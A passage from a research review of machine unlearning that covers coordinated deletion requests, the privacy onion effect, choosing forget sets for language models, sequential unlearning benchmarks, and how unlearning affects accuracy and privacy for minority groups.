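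The second factor Zhao and colleagues found is entanglement, which is how much the forget and retain sets overlap in the model's features. They measure it by dividing the spread within the two sets by the distance between their centres. All the methods performed worse when entanglement was high, and the performance of relabelling methods dropped most. Zhao and colleagues suspect that teaching a model a wrong label for one picture also changes its answers for similar pictures in the retain set.

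The next test used a mixed forget set, with 1,000 pictures from each level of memorisation. A score of 1 meant a perfect match with retraining. SalUn scored 0.73 and fine-tuning 0.85. Leaving the least memorised pictures alone, using fine-tuning to forget the middle group and SalUn to forget the most memorised scored 0.97. Splitting the set into random thirds and unlearning them in turn didn't help, so the gain came from sorting the pictures by memorisation.

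Most training pictures have low memorisation scores, which supports Naderloui and colleagues' view that random forget sets understate the risk.

### When people coordinate their requests

Cianfarani and Cohen ask how the people making deletion requests can affect the model. They call a requester adaptive if later requests can depend on how the model changed after earlier ones. SISA's guarantee can fail when requests are adaptive. A requester is collective if it can act on knowledge of the whole training set, as when the members of a romance authors' guild vote to withdraw all their books together. Participants in a medical study who don't know each other can only make individual requests.

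A small version of their main example shows why coordination matters. Suppose a population has two equally common groups, and everyone in a group has the same label. The model learns a group's label from a single example and guesses if it has none. The training data contain about 5,000 examples of each group, though the exact numbers are random, and people can delete 5,000 examples in total.

Random deletions would leave about 2,500 examples of each group, and the model would still make no mistakes. But if one group has only 4,950 examples, requesters who know this can delete them all. The model then has to guess for half the population, and its error rises from 0 to 25%.

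Individual requesters can follow a shared rule, such as deleting the first group before the second, but they don't know which group is small enough. Their rule succeeds about half the time, so the average error is 12.5%. Collective requesters fail only when both groups have more than 5,000 examples, which happens about a quarter of the time, so their average error is 18.75%, or 1.5 times as high. The operator retrains from scratch in this example, so none of the damage comes from imperfect unlearning.

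Cianfarani and Cohen also trained an 18-layer network on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images, then deleted 9,000 of them in batches of 1,000, retraining after each batch. To find damaging deletions, they estimated each image's Shapley value, which is its average contribution to accuracy when added to different subsets of the data. Test accuracy started at roughly 88% and fell to 83.2% with random deletions. It fell to 81.6% when they deleted the most valuable images first, and to 62.7% when they also recalculated the values as the data shrank.

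Cianfarani and Cohen prove that adaptivity cannot help an ideal collective requester when the operator retrains, because the final model depends only on which examples are gone, and someone with full knowledge of the data could have picked them at the start. Recalculating therefore probably has a large effect because it corrects a poor first estimate of which pictures to delete together.

The experiments provide less evidence about coordination. An individual version of the requester, which estimated each picture's value against a different sample of data, did less damage than random deletion. Cianfarani and Cohen attribute this to a noisy estimate.

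When SCRUB was used instead of retraining, deleting the most valuable pictures in the original order caused no visible loss of accuracy, even after 9,000 deletions. This result would improve SCRUB's score on a benchmark that rewards high test accuracy. But retraining without the same pictures lowers accuracy by several points, so the SCRUB model may still be benefiting from data it was supposed to forget.

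These results come from one network and one dataset, and the requesters set out to do harm. An operator could also collect new data to replace what people withdraw.

### Deletions that expose other people

Deletion can also affect the privacy of people who didn't ask for it. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) trained 200,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10 to find the 5,000 pictures most exposed to membership inference. They then removed these pictures, trained models on the remaining data, and repeated the attack.

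At a false positive rate of 0.01%, the attack originally identified 1.5% of all training pictures, but only 0.1% of the 45,000 less exposed ones. Removing the 5,000 more exposed pictures should therefore have lowered its success rate to 0.1%. Instead, the attack identified 0.6% of the remaining pictures, because some that had been safe were now exposed.

Several controls support this result. Removing 5,000 random pictures, or the 5,000 safest, left the attack about as successful as before. Two independent sets of 100,000 models gave almost identical exposure scores, which rules out noise. Adding 5,000 unrelated pictures with random labels didn't restore the protection, so the model hadn't simply gained spare capacity to memorise the remaining pictures.

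The likely explanation is that once the most unusual picture of a certain kind is removed, the next most unusual one stands out. In one case, removing 10 carefully chosen pictures raised the attack's accuracy on another picture from 66% to 81%. Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker could exploit this by requesting deletions that expose a particular person.

This effect occurs even with full retraining, unlike the exposure of retained pictures that Hayes and colleagues found with approximate methods. Comparing an unlearned model with a retrained one can't reveal the effect, since the retrained model exposes the same people. A benchmark would have to compare the risk to the remaining people before and after the deletion.

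### From a request to a list of documents

All these experiments assume that the operator knows which examples to delete, but requests involving language models often name a behaviour or a work instead. *GRACE* (2026) notes that users and legal bodies can point to an unwanted output without being able to identify the training examples behind it. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a fact may come from records nobody knows about.

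*What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) introduces CleanSlate, a benchmark for choosing which data to forget. It contains 4,616 songs from the American charts and 50 books. A request names 50 works that the model should stop reproducing. A search procedure turns the request into a forget set, which then goes to an unlearning method.

The relevant text can be in unexpected places. Lyrics from Rick Astley's "Never Gonna Give You Up" appear in a Python file on GitHub, a newspaper report about a flash mob and a review of a sandwich. In one training collection, matches of at least five words cover 94% of the lyrics and are spread over at least 147 documents. The text can also be older than the work. About 20% of the words in The Weeknd's "Red Terror" match a collection assembled before the song came out, because the song quotes a poem from 1910.

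To measure reproduction, Jha and colleagues give the model 100 characters of a work and calculate the probability that it continues with exactly the next 100. They count the passage as extractable if this probability is at least 0.001. The model should still be able to reproduce other works and answer questions about the works chosen for unlearning, such as where the Dursleys make Harry Potter sleep.

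The table compares forget sets found by searching for similar words (BM25) or exact matches (Infini-gram) with a forget set made of the test passages themselves. Results are averages over six models after unlearning with SimNPO. The first two columns give the drop in the number of extractable passages, and the last two give changes in percentage points.

| Source of the forget set | Named works | Other works | Questions about the works | General abilities |
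|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar words | 21.4% | 23.4% | −1.1 | −0.5 |
| Exact matches | 21.6% | 26.2% | −1.2 | −0.4 |
| Test passages | 99.4% | 86.3% | −6.5 | −5.5 |

Using searches to choose the data to forget left most of the named passages extractable, and it reduced reproduction of other works slightly more than reproduction of the named ones. Using the test passages as the data to forget stopped nearly all the unwanted reproduction, but it also stopped most reproduction of other works and lowered one Llama model's score on a set of reasoning tasks by 37.6 points.

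The choice of unlearning method matters as much as the search. Jha and colleagues tried UNDIAL on three of the models, with the same forget sets from the word search. UNDIAL trains a model to imitate a copy of itself that gives the forgotten words lower scores. The drop for named works rose from 10.5% with SimNPO to 98.2%, so the search had found enough text for strong suppression. But the drop for other works also rose, from 18.7% to 83.5%. With the test passages, UNDIAL left general abilities unchanged on average, but the drop for other works was again large, at 84%.

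The content of the retain set and the sizes of the forget sets may both have contributed to the losses. The retain set consisted of 1,646 Wikipedia passages, so the training never rewarded the model for keeping other songs. For the largest model, the word search produced 2,737 passages to forget and the test-passage method produced 67,323, so the test-passage method involved far more training steps. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of choosing better text from the effect of using more of it.

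Jha and colleagues cite evidence that models can complete a text word for word even after researchers have found and removed every exact match from the training data. *From Domains to Instances* (2026) proposes that the ideal forget set should include paraphrases and logical consequences of the unwanted text, whether or not they were in the training data. Using such a set may suppress the information more reliably, but if it includes text the model never trained on, it no longer defines a retrained model for comparison. CleanSlate also lacks a retrained model, so it measures suppression.

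### One request after another

Deletion requests also keep arriving after the first one. *Continual Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models via Transition-based Regularization* (2026) says that after $k$ requests, the model should behave like one retrained without any of the $k$ deleted items. The operator may have to achieve this without the earlier items, because it discarded each one after processing it. *ICCU* (2026) assumes that operators collect requests and process them in rounds, and adds that the order of the requests shouldn't affect the model's final behaviour.

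Approximate methods start each round of unlearning from the model the last round produced. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* warns that errors too small to matter in one round can therefore add up. A later update can also bring back something the model had forgotten, or suppress it further and weaken the model's other abilities.

*Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* tests continual unlearning on TOFU's 5% split with a 1-billion-weight Llama model, removing the split's ten authors in five requests of two each. After each request, it scores forgetting on all the authors removed so far. The last column gives exact memorisation (the share of answer tokens the model still ranks first) after the fifth request.

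| Method | Model utility after request 1 | After request 3 | After request 5 | Exact memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| "I don't know" training | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| NPO | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| NPO with COP | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| O³ | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| ALKN | 0.53 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.06 |

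After one unlearning request, training the model to answer "I don't know" looks better than gradient ascent, but after two more requests it leaves the model nearly useless. COP, the paper's own method, records the activations that earlier forget sets produce and blocks weight changes that would alter the model's response to them. Each request leaves fewer directions in which later updates can change the model, so this protection can last for only a limited number of requests.

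The forgetting scores are averages over all requests so far, so they could hide the model's recovery of knowledge about the first two authors if it had forgotten the other eight well. The tests also used only one random seed, reused the questions from the unlearning, and included no relearning attacks.

Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *FIT to Forget*, extended the sequence to 300 requests. Their benchmark, PCH, has 600 invented items of personal, copyrighted and harmful content. Its forgetting score compares the unlearned model with one that never trained on the forget set:

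$$\text{forget degree} = \max\left(0,\ 1-\left|\frac{F_u}{F_r}-1\right|\right),$$

where $F_u$ and $F_r$ are the two models' scores on the forgotten items, each combining answer probability, word overlap and token accuracy. If the retrained model scores 0.4, an unlearned model gets 0.75 whether it scores 0.3 or 0.5, so forgetting too much costs as much as forgetting too little. Retain utility uses the same formula on the retain set.

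With Llama-3-8B, gradient ascent scored 0 on both measures after 60 requests. NPO's retain utility fell from 0.28 after 60 requests to 0.09 after 300, but the model still scored 58% on MMLU, compared with 66% for the retrained model. A test of general knowledge alone would not have revealed most of the damage. FIT, Xu and colleagues' method, skips repetitive requests, chooses a gentler or harsher method for each remaining one and updates only a quarter of the layers. After 300 requests, it still had a forget degree of 0.73 and a retain utility of 0.71.

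Results for ALKN, which is designed to change different weights for each request, differ sharply between these two papers. It ruined the small Llama model within three requests on TOFU, but kept a retain utility of 0.62 after 300 requests on PCH. The models, data and settings all differ, and each paper tested ALKN as a rival to its own method.

Performance also doesn't always decline steadily. In a test on RWKU's famous people, the model unlearned with gradient ascent had a utility of 0.004 after the fourth request and 0.37 after the fifth. Measuring only the final model would have missed the collapse.

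Protecting utility can weaken forgetting. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) tested four successive unlearning requests on MUSE's news articles. With SimNPO, the score for retained knowledge fell from 0.475 after the first request to 0.298 after the fourth. Adding a term that separates forgotten from retained text inside the model kept that score nearly constant (0.423 after the first request and 0.410 after the fourth), but the forgetting score fell from 0.84 to 0.60. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning*, which removes up to 90% of TOFU's authors in nine steps, reports the average of forgetting and utility, which would largely hide such a trade-off.

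### What a realistic benchmark would specify

A benchmark based on realistic requests would have to fix several things that a ready-made forget set leaves out:

- **The request.** It may name a record, a person, a work or a behaviour. Unless it names records, the benchmark also has to specify which text the operator can search, and score the search and the unlearning both separately and together.
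- **The people asking.** The benchmark needs a rule for who asks, such as people with unusual records, members of an organisation or people reacting to the model's latest answers. It also has to say how much they know about the data and each other.
- **The timing.** This includes the number of requests, their order, how many the operator handles at once, and whether it still has the data from earlier ones. Running the same requests in several orders would show how much the result depends on chance.
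- **The measurements after each request.** These should cover each earlier request separately, the model's utility, and the privacy of the people who remain.
- **The reference model.** It should leave out everything deleted so far, so the target changes with each request.

The last requirement takes a lot of computing time. Retraining a 7-billion-weight model on TOFU takes roughly five hours on one GPU, so at that rate, references for all 300 steps of a long sequence would take about two months. Retraining only after every thirtieth request would take about two days, and researchers could still measure utility and earlier forgetting at every step in between.

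## Effects on fairness and on minority groups

Unlearning can affect groups of people unequally in two ways. The model may become less accurate or less fair for some of the people whose data it keeps. An attacker may also be able to detect a minority's deleted records more easily than other people's. Average scores can hide both problems, and each needs its own test.

### Measuring fairness

The simplest measure is per-group accuracy, the share of a group's examples that the model gets right. Suppose a majority makes up 90% of the test data and a minority 10%, and unlearning raises accuracy for the majority from 95% to 95.5% but lowers it for the minority from 85% to 75%. Overall accuracy falls by 0.55 points, from 94.0% to 93.45%, while the gap between the groups grows from 10 points to 20.5.

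When a model makes decisions about people, it also matters which errors it makes. Take a model that decides who gets a loan. Let $\hat y = 1$ mean that it approves someone, $y = 1$ that the person would repay, and $s$ the person's group, with 1 for the advantaged group and 0 for the other. Two common measures, both used by Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023) in *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair*, are the statistical parity difference (SPD) and the equal opportunity difference (EOD):

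$$\mathrm{SPD} = P(\hat y = 1 \mid s = 0) - P(\hat y = 1 \mid s = 1),$$

$$\mathrm{EOD} = P(\hat y = 1 \mid s = 0, y = 1) - P(\hat y = 1 \mid s = 1, y = 1).$$

Statistical parity difference (SPD) compares how often the two groups get loans, and equal opportunity difference (EOD) makes the same comparison only among people who would repay. The two measures can give different results. If 60% of the advantaged group and 40% of the other group would repay, a lender that predicted repayment perfectly would have an EOD of 0 but an SPD of −0.2. Equalised odds is stricter than equal opportunity because it also requires equal approval rates among people who would not repay. A model that refuses everyone has a perfect score on all these measures, so a fairness score means little without the model's accuracy.

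A tester needs both the original model and one retrained without the deleted data to find out why accuracy on a minority group fell after unlearning. If accuracy drops from 85% to 75% and the retrained model also scores 75%, the likely cause is the missing data. If the retrained model still scores 85%, the unlearning method caused the drop.

### Conflicting results on SISA

Koch and Soll concluded in *No Matter How You Slice It* (2023) that unlearning with SISA harms minority classes. Oesterling, Ma and colleagues cite that paper in *Fair Machine Unlearning* (2024) as showing that SISA and fairness are incompatible.

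This could happen because SISA trains a separate model on each shard. If a class has 20 examples and the operator spreads the data at random over 20 shards, each shard has a 36% chance of containing none of them. On average, about 7 of the 20 models would be trained without the class and so could not vote for it, and most of the others would be trained on only one or two examples. Bourtoule and colleagues note that every deletion also makes the shards smaller, so the problem can get worse as requests accumulate.

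Zhang and colleagues found no such pattern. They trained small neural networks on three datasets: Adult (predicting who has a high income), Bank (who will open a term deposit) and COMPAS (which defendants will reoffend). They used between 5 and 20 shards and compared groups by sex, race or age. One of their measures was disparate impact, the ratio of the two groups' approval rates (SPD is the difference). By this measure, results with more shards were fairer for race in Adult and age in Bank, but less fair for sex in Adult and COMPAS. Deleting 1% to 20% of the records at random had no clear effect on fairness either.

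They then deleted half of one group's records, this time using a version of SISA that puts the people most likely to request deletion in the same shards. This version had the fairest disparate impact in nine of ten comparisons with other approaches, including full retraining. It isn't clear why grouping people this way would help, and the operator has to know beforehand which group will request deletion.

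Differences in the data probably explain much of the disagreement. A minority class is a rare label that the model has to predict, but the members of the minority groups that Zhang and colleagues studied have the same two labels as everyone else. Their groups were also large. With 20 shards, each model for the Adult dataset trains on nearly 2,000 records, almost 200 of them from the racial minority. A small network can learn a simple task from that many records, but an image classifier cannot learn a class from one or two examples.

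The choice of fairness measure could also affect the results. Disparate impact and SPD compare the groups' approval rates, so they can stay the same or improve while the model gets worse for everyone. SISA's accuracy on Adult and Bank did fall, by less than 10%. Oesterling and colleagues, who used equalised odds and a simpler model, found that SISA's results varied a lot and were sometimes less fair than those from retraining.

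Kadhe, Halimi and colleagues (2023), in *FairSISA*, tested SISA on language models that detect toxic posts, using about 20,000 posts from Twitter and Gab. To measure fairness, they compared posts that mentioned religion with posts that did not, and did the same for race. Accuracy fell as the number of shards rose from one to seven, but the fairness scores followed no steady trend. With the BERT model and three shards, SISA was consistently less fair on religion than a single model was. For DistilGPT2, it was less fair on race.

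Their remedy changes the models' answers after training. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 20% of harmless posts that mention religion but 10% of other harmless posts. Reversing half the flags on posts that mention religion would equalise these rates, but it would also let through half the toxic posts the classifier had caught in that group. The correction therefore sets the probability of changing each answer to satisfy equalised odds with the smallest loss of accuracy.

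The operator of an ensemble can correct each model before the vote or correct the final vote. Kadhe and colleagues found that correcting each model first generally gave the best balance between accuracy and fairness, and correcting the final vote the worst. They also derived a correction that sets a separate probability for every possible combination of votes, and proved that it is the most accurate correction of this kind that satisfies equalised odds. However, it requires setting $2^{S+1}$ probabilities for $S$ shards, which is 256 for seven shards and over two million for twenty.

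A correction of this kind requires knowing which group each post belongs to, and the operator has to fit it to labelled data. If those data include a deleted post, the operator must refit the correction without it, or the whole system no longer meets the definition of exact unlearning.

### When one group leaves

Deletion requests may come mostly from one group. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that wealthy and highly educated people are more likely to make them. Those in the group who stay then depend on a model that has fewer examples of people like them. Oesterling and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which the model gets worse for the group, so more of its members leave.

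De Min, Roy and colleagues (2025) measured this loss in *Group-robust Machine Unlearning*. They used an 18-layer network for three tasks: recognising blond hair in the celebrity photographs of CelebA, telling waterbirds from land birds in Waterbirds, and estimating a person's age in FairFace. For each dataset, they deleted half of one group's training pictures and retrained the network. The table gives accuracy on test pictures.

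| Group that leaves | All groups, original | All groups, retrained | This group, original | This group, retrained | This group, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA: blond men | 95.9% | 95.9% | 40.6% | 34.4% | 41.3% |
| Waterbirds: waterbirds on land | 87.7% | 86.5% | 56.6% | 49.4% | 51.6% |
| FairFace: African American people aged 20–29 | 57.2% | 56.5% | 71.2% | 58.7% | 69.6% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but accuracy fell by 6 to 13 points for the groups that lost half their pictures. Full retraining caused these drops, so even perfect unlearning would not have prevented them.

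A group's size before the deletions strongly affects how much accuracy falls for that group. Blond men make up only 0.8% of the CelebA training pictures, and when De Min and colleagues removed most of those pictures, accuracy for the group fell by about 20 points. Women who aren't blonde make up 44%, and removing most of their pictures had only a mild effect. Zhang and colleagues may have seen little change in fairness when they retrained without half of a group because their groups were much larger.

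Most blond people in the dataset are women, so the model learns to use gender as a clue to hair colour and is less accurate on blond men. Kwon, Kim and colleagues find in *Easy to Learn, Yet Hard to Forget* that such misleading correlations can also make unlearning much less effective.

The last column of the table shows De Min and colleagues' remedy. During retraining, they draw the group's remaining pictures more often, so that the group keeps its original share of the training examples. If $n_g$ is the number of pictures from group $g$ in the original data and $n'_g$ the number that remain, each remaining picture gets the weight

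$$\alpha_g = \frac{n_g}{n'_g}.$$

When half of a group's pictures are removed, training uses each remaining picture from that group twice as often as before, relative to pictures from groups that lost none. This restored accuracy on CelebA and most of it on FairFace. It helped less on Waterbirds, where a tenth of the group is only five pictures. De Min and colleagues think the network overfits to the few that remain. Repeating those pictures might also make them easier to identify by membership inference, which would shift a privacy risk onto the people whose pictures remain.

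Approximate methods can use the same weights. Adding them to SCRUB raised the group's accuracy on FairFace from 61.3% to 70.2%. De Min and colleagues also propose a method called MIU, which makes the model's features for forgotten pictures less informative about their group and label, while preserving this information for the retain set. With reweighting, MIU matched SCRUB on FairFace and did better on Waterbirds, where the group's accuracy was 53.7% with MIU and 44.3% with SCRUB.

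Oesterling and colleagues build fairness into training instead. They add a penalty to the loss that compares each person in group $a$ with each person in group $b$ who has the same label:

$$\left(\frac{1}{n_a n_b}\sum_{i \in a}\sum_{j \in b}\mathbf{1}[y_i = y_j]\,(z_i - z_j)\right)^2.$$

Here $z_i$ is the model's score for person $i$, $n_a$ and $n_b$ are the sizes of the groups, and $\mathbf{1}[y_i = y_j]$ is 1 if the labels match and 0 otherwise. The penalty is large when one group tends to get higher scores than the other among people with the same label.

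The fairness penalty also makes deletion harder. Most certified methods assume that the loss is a sum with one term per person, which lets the operator calculate what a deleted person contributed. With this penalty, each person's contribution depends on everyone in the other group. Oesterling and colleagues derive an update that accounts for these comparisons and takes a single step towards the retrained model. With noise added during training, the update satisfies the $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ definition of unlearning. They also prove a limit on how much less fair the updated model can be than the retrained one. The update was between 2 and 20 times as fast as retraining.

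They tested it on COMPAS, Adult and a survey of high school students, deleting data at random, from the racial minority or from the majority. In nearly all these tests, the unlearned model was about as fair as one retrained with the penalty, and fairer than models trained without the penalty. But the minority makes up only a tenth of Adult, and when nearly all of the minority's data was deleted, the results varied widely between runs. A penalty that compares two groups can't work well once one of them has almost disappeared. The proofs cover only models with a convex loss, such as logistic regression.

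Deleting a minority group's records doesn't always harm that group. On the Adult dataset, the methods without a fairness penalty produced fairer models as more minority records were deleted, perhaps because some of those records were unusual and had skewed the model.

### Which retrained model to compare with

If retraining makes a model less fair, a method that matches the retrained model perfectly will reproduce that unfairness. De Min and colleagues therefore score methods by their distance from a model retrained with reweighting. Oesterling and colleagues compare their method with a model retrained with a fairness penalty.

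The second choice fits the usual definition of unlearning, because retraining should include a fairness penalty if the original training did. Reweighting fits less well, because the weights depend on how many people from each group have left the dataset, which the retain set alone doesn't show. That count reveals very little about any one person, but it is still information about the forget set. An operator could avoid using it by fixing each group's share in advance, for instance from census figures.

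The choice of reference model can also decide whether a method seems to have forgotten. On CelebA's forget set, accuracy is 41.9% for the original model, 31.3% for the plain retrained model and 39.7% for the reweighted one. A method that scores 40% is almost nine points above the plain retrained model, so it seems to have kept much of the forget set, but it nearly matches the reweighted model. The original model is also only about two points above the reweighted one, so forget accuracy can hardly show whether unlearning took place when the reweighted model is the reference.

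De Min and colleagues suggest checking whether accuracy on the forget set is close to accuracy on new pictures from the same group. This check can't work on CelebA, where the two figures were already within 1.3 points of each other before any unlearning. It is more useful on Waterbirds, where the original model scores 84.5% on the forget set and 56.6% on new pictures from the same group, while MIU with reweighting scores 54.8% and 53.7%.

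Using only a fair reference would confuse whether the data's influence is gone with which groups lose accuracy. Distance from the plain retrained model is still the better evidence for the first question, and comparing each group's accuracy with its accuracy under the original model answers the second. A model can pass one test and fail the other, so an operator needs both results.

### Weaker protection for rare records

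Unlearning can also protect some people whose data is removed less well than others, even if the model is equally accurate for every group. Wei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning*, argue that the usual tests miss this problem because their randomly chosen forget sets rarely include unusual records.

Their main dataset is a collection of emails from the company Enron, many of which contain phone numbers. The Houston area code, 713, appears 135,307 times, and the code 484, for Allentown in Pennsylvania, appears once. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned language models on samples of the emails and then unlearned 1% of the training set, chosen in one of three ways:

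- **Random:** emails chosen at random, as in most tests.
- **Canary:** the same emails, but with every area code changed to the rarest one before training.
- **Minority:** real emails with the rarest area codes.

The random and canary sets differ only in the area code, so any difference in leakage between them must come from the area code. The minority set shows how large the difference is for real emails.

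The leakage measure is MUSE's privacy-leakage score with the sign reversed, so a positive score means that a membership-inference attack can still detect the forgotten emails as training data, and a negative one means that the unlearning went too far. If the attack's AUC is 0.5 on the retrained model, a score of 0.3 means that it is 0.65 on the unlearned one. The table shows results for GPT-2 with the Min-K% attack.

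| Method | Random | Canary | Minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.300 | 0.447 | 0.524 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.151 | 0.242 | 0.171 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.293 | 0.435 | 0.511 |
| SCRUB | 0.295 | 0.450 | 0.527 |
| Langevin unlearning | 0.160 | 0.258 | 0.264 |

After unlearning with SCRUB, leakage was 78% higher for minority emails than for random ones. With GPT-2, leakage was higher for rare records in all 42 comparisons across seven unlearning methods and three attacks, and at least 20% higher in 38 of them.

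Before any unlearning (first row), leakage was already 75% higher for the minority emails, so most of the inequality comes from what the model memorised during fine-tuning. SCRUB and NegGrad+ left the inequality in place because they removed almost nothing from any of the sets. One reason may be that Wei and colleagues limited every method to a small amount of computation, equal to ten passes over the forget set. Gradient ascent reduced leakage by about two thirds for the minority emails, compared with half for the random ones.

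The results for Llama-2-7B are less consistent. Leakage was lower for rare records in 12 of the 42 comparisons, and in 11 of these the method had overshot on the random emails. Some of the percentages are also misleading. In one case leakage rose by 1,400%, but only because the score for random emails was almost zero (−0.005, compared with 0.065 for the canaries).

The canary test also has a weakness, because all the altered emails share an area code and the model can learn from any of them that this code is common. Some of the extra leakage may therefore reflect general knowledge of the code rather than memory of particular emails. The minority set partly addresses this objection because it consists of real emails.

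"Minority" here means any kind of record that is rare in the training data. Wei and colleagues repeated the tests with rare email domains and with rare years in a set of European human rights judgments, and found a similar pattern. None of these is a demographic group. The results show that rare records tend to leak more, which agrees with Naderloui and colleagues' finding for highly memorised pictures. Whether members of an ethnic or religious minority face a higher risk depends on how unusual their records are in a particular dataset.

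Wei and colleagues propose running all three tests and reporting the highest leakage, together with the worst loss of utility. By this standard, Langevin unlearning had the best balance of privacy and utility. It adds noise during both the original training and the unlearning, so an operator would have to adopt it before any requests arrive. Gradient ascent did about as well on the phone numbers but badly damaged the model in the tests on email domains.

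### Shifts between groups in an image classifier

Forgetting an entire group can also change how a model treats similar groups. Haruna, Dauda and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning*, studied this in CLIP, a model that matches pictures with descriptions. They gave it photographs from CelebA and four descriptions to choose from: a young woman, a young man, an old woman and an old man. They tried to make it forget young women in three ways. Prompt Erasure deletes the description "a photo of a young woman". Prompt Reweighting also deletes it, but mixes part of it into the other descriptions. The refusal vector method finds the direction that distinguishes young women from everyone else and removes it from every picture's representation.

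The table gives each group's accuracy, calculated from the published averages and changes, for the smallest of the three CLIP models reported in most detail.

| Group | Original | Prompt Erasure | Prompt Reweighting | Refusal vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young women (forgotten) | 99% | 0% | 0% | 64% |
| Young men | 92% | 93% | 78% | 63% |
| Old women | 26% | 97% | 96% | 26% |
| Old men | 45% | 45% | 74% | 11% |

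CLIP had presumably labelled most old women as young, and once that option was gone, it chose the right label for nearly all of them. Prompt Erasure hardly affected young men. Haruna and colleagues attribute this to how CLIP represents faces. On average, young women's pictures are more similar to old women's (0.945) than to young men's (0.885).

They conclude that forgetting one group makes the model less fair, because the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups grew from 73 points to 97 with Prompt Erasure. But this gap includes the forgotten group, whose accuracy is zero by design. Among the three retained groups, the gap shrank from 67 points to 52 with Prompt Erasure and to 22 with Prompt Reweighting. Their redistribution score averages the size of the changes regardless of direction, so it counts the old women's gain of 71 points as harm. The clearer evidence of harm is that young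 men lost 14 points with Prompt Reweighting, and both groups of men lost about 30 points or more with the refusal vector.

Per-group accuracy also does not show what happens to the young women, who still appear in the photographs and are now always mislabeled. The test set has 10,331 young women and 1,916 old women. If CLIP labels nearly all the young women as old, only about 15% of the faces it labels "old woman" would show an old woman.

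The study tests suppression, since its methods leave CLIP's weights unchanged and edit only the descriptions or the representations. The forget set consists of test photographs. Haruna and colleagues had no retrained model for comparison, so nobody knows how a version of CLIP trained without young women would label the other groups. They also leave open whether methods that change the weights, such as SCRUB, cause similar shifts.

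### What the main benchmarks report

None of the standard scores for TOFU, MUSE, RWKU or WMDP gives separate results for demographic groups. Haruna and colleagues criticize unlearning benchmarks more generally for measuring forgetting and utility but not shifts between retained groups. Results for groups come mainly from papers devoted to the question, such as Pan, Ying and colleagues' *On the Group Disparities Arising from Machine Unlearning* (2026).

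Some benchmarks could report results by group with little extra work. TOFU's fictional authors have assigned birthplaces, so researchers could compare how well a model still answers questions about retained authors from different regions. The organisers of the NeurIPS competition could score each age group separately.

The main obstacle to reporting results by group is the small number of examples. With 100 test examples from a minority, an accuracy of 85% has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so a benchmark could easily miss a loss of 5 points. TOFU's smallest forget set has only two authors, far too few to compare protection between groups. A benchmark that reports group results would need to include extra examples from small groups, both in its test data and among the records to be forgotten.
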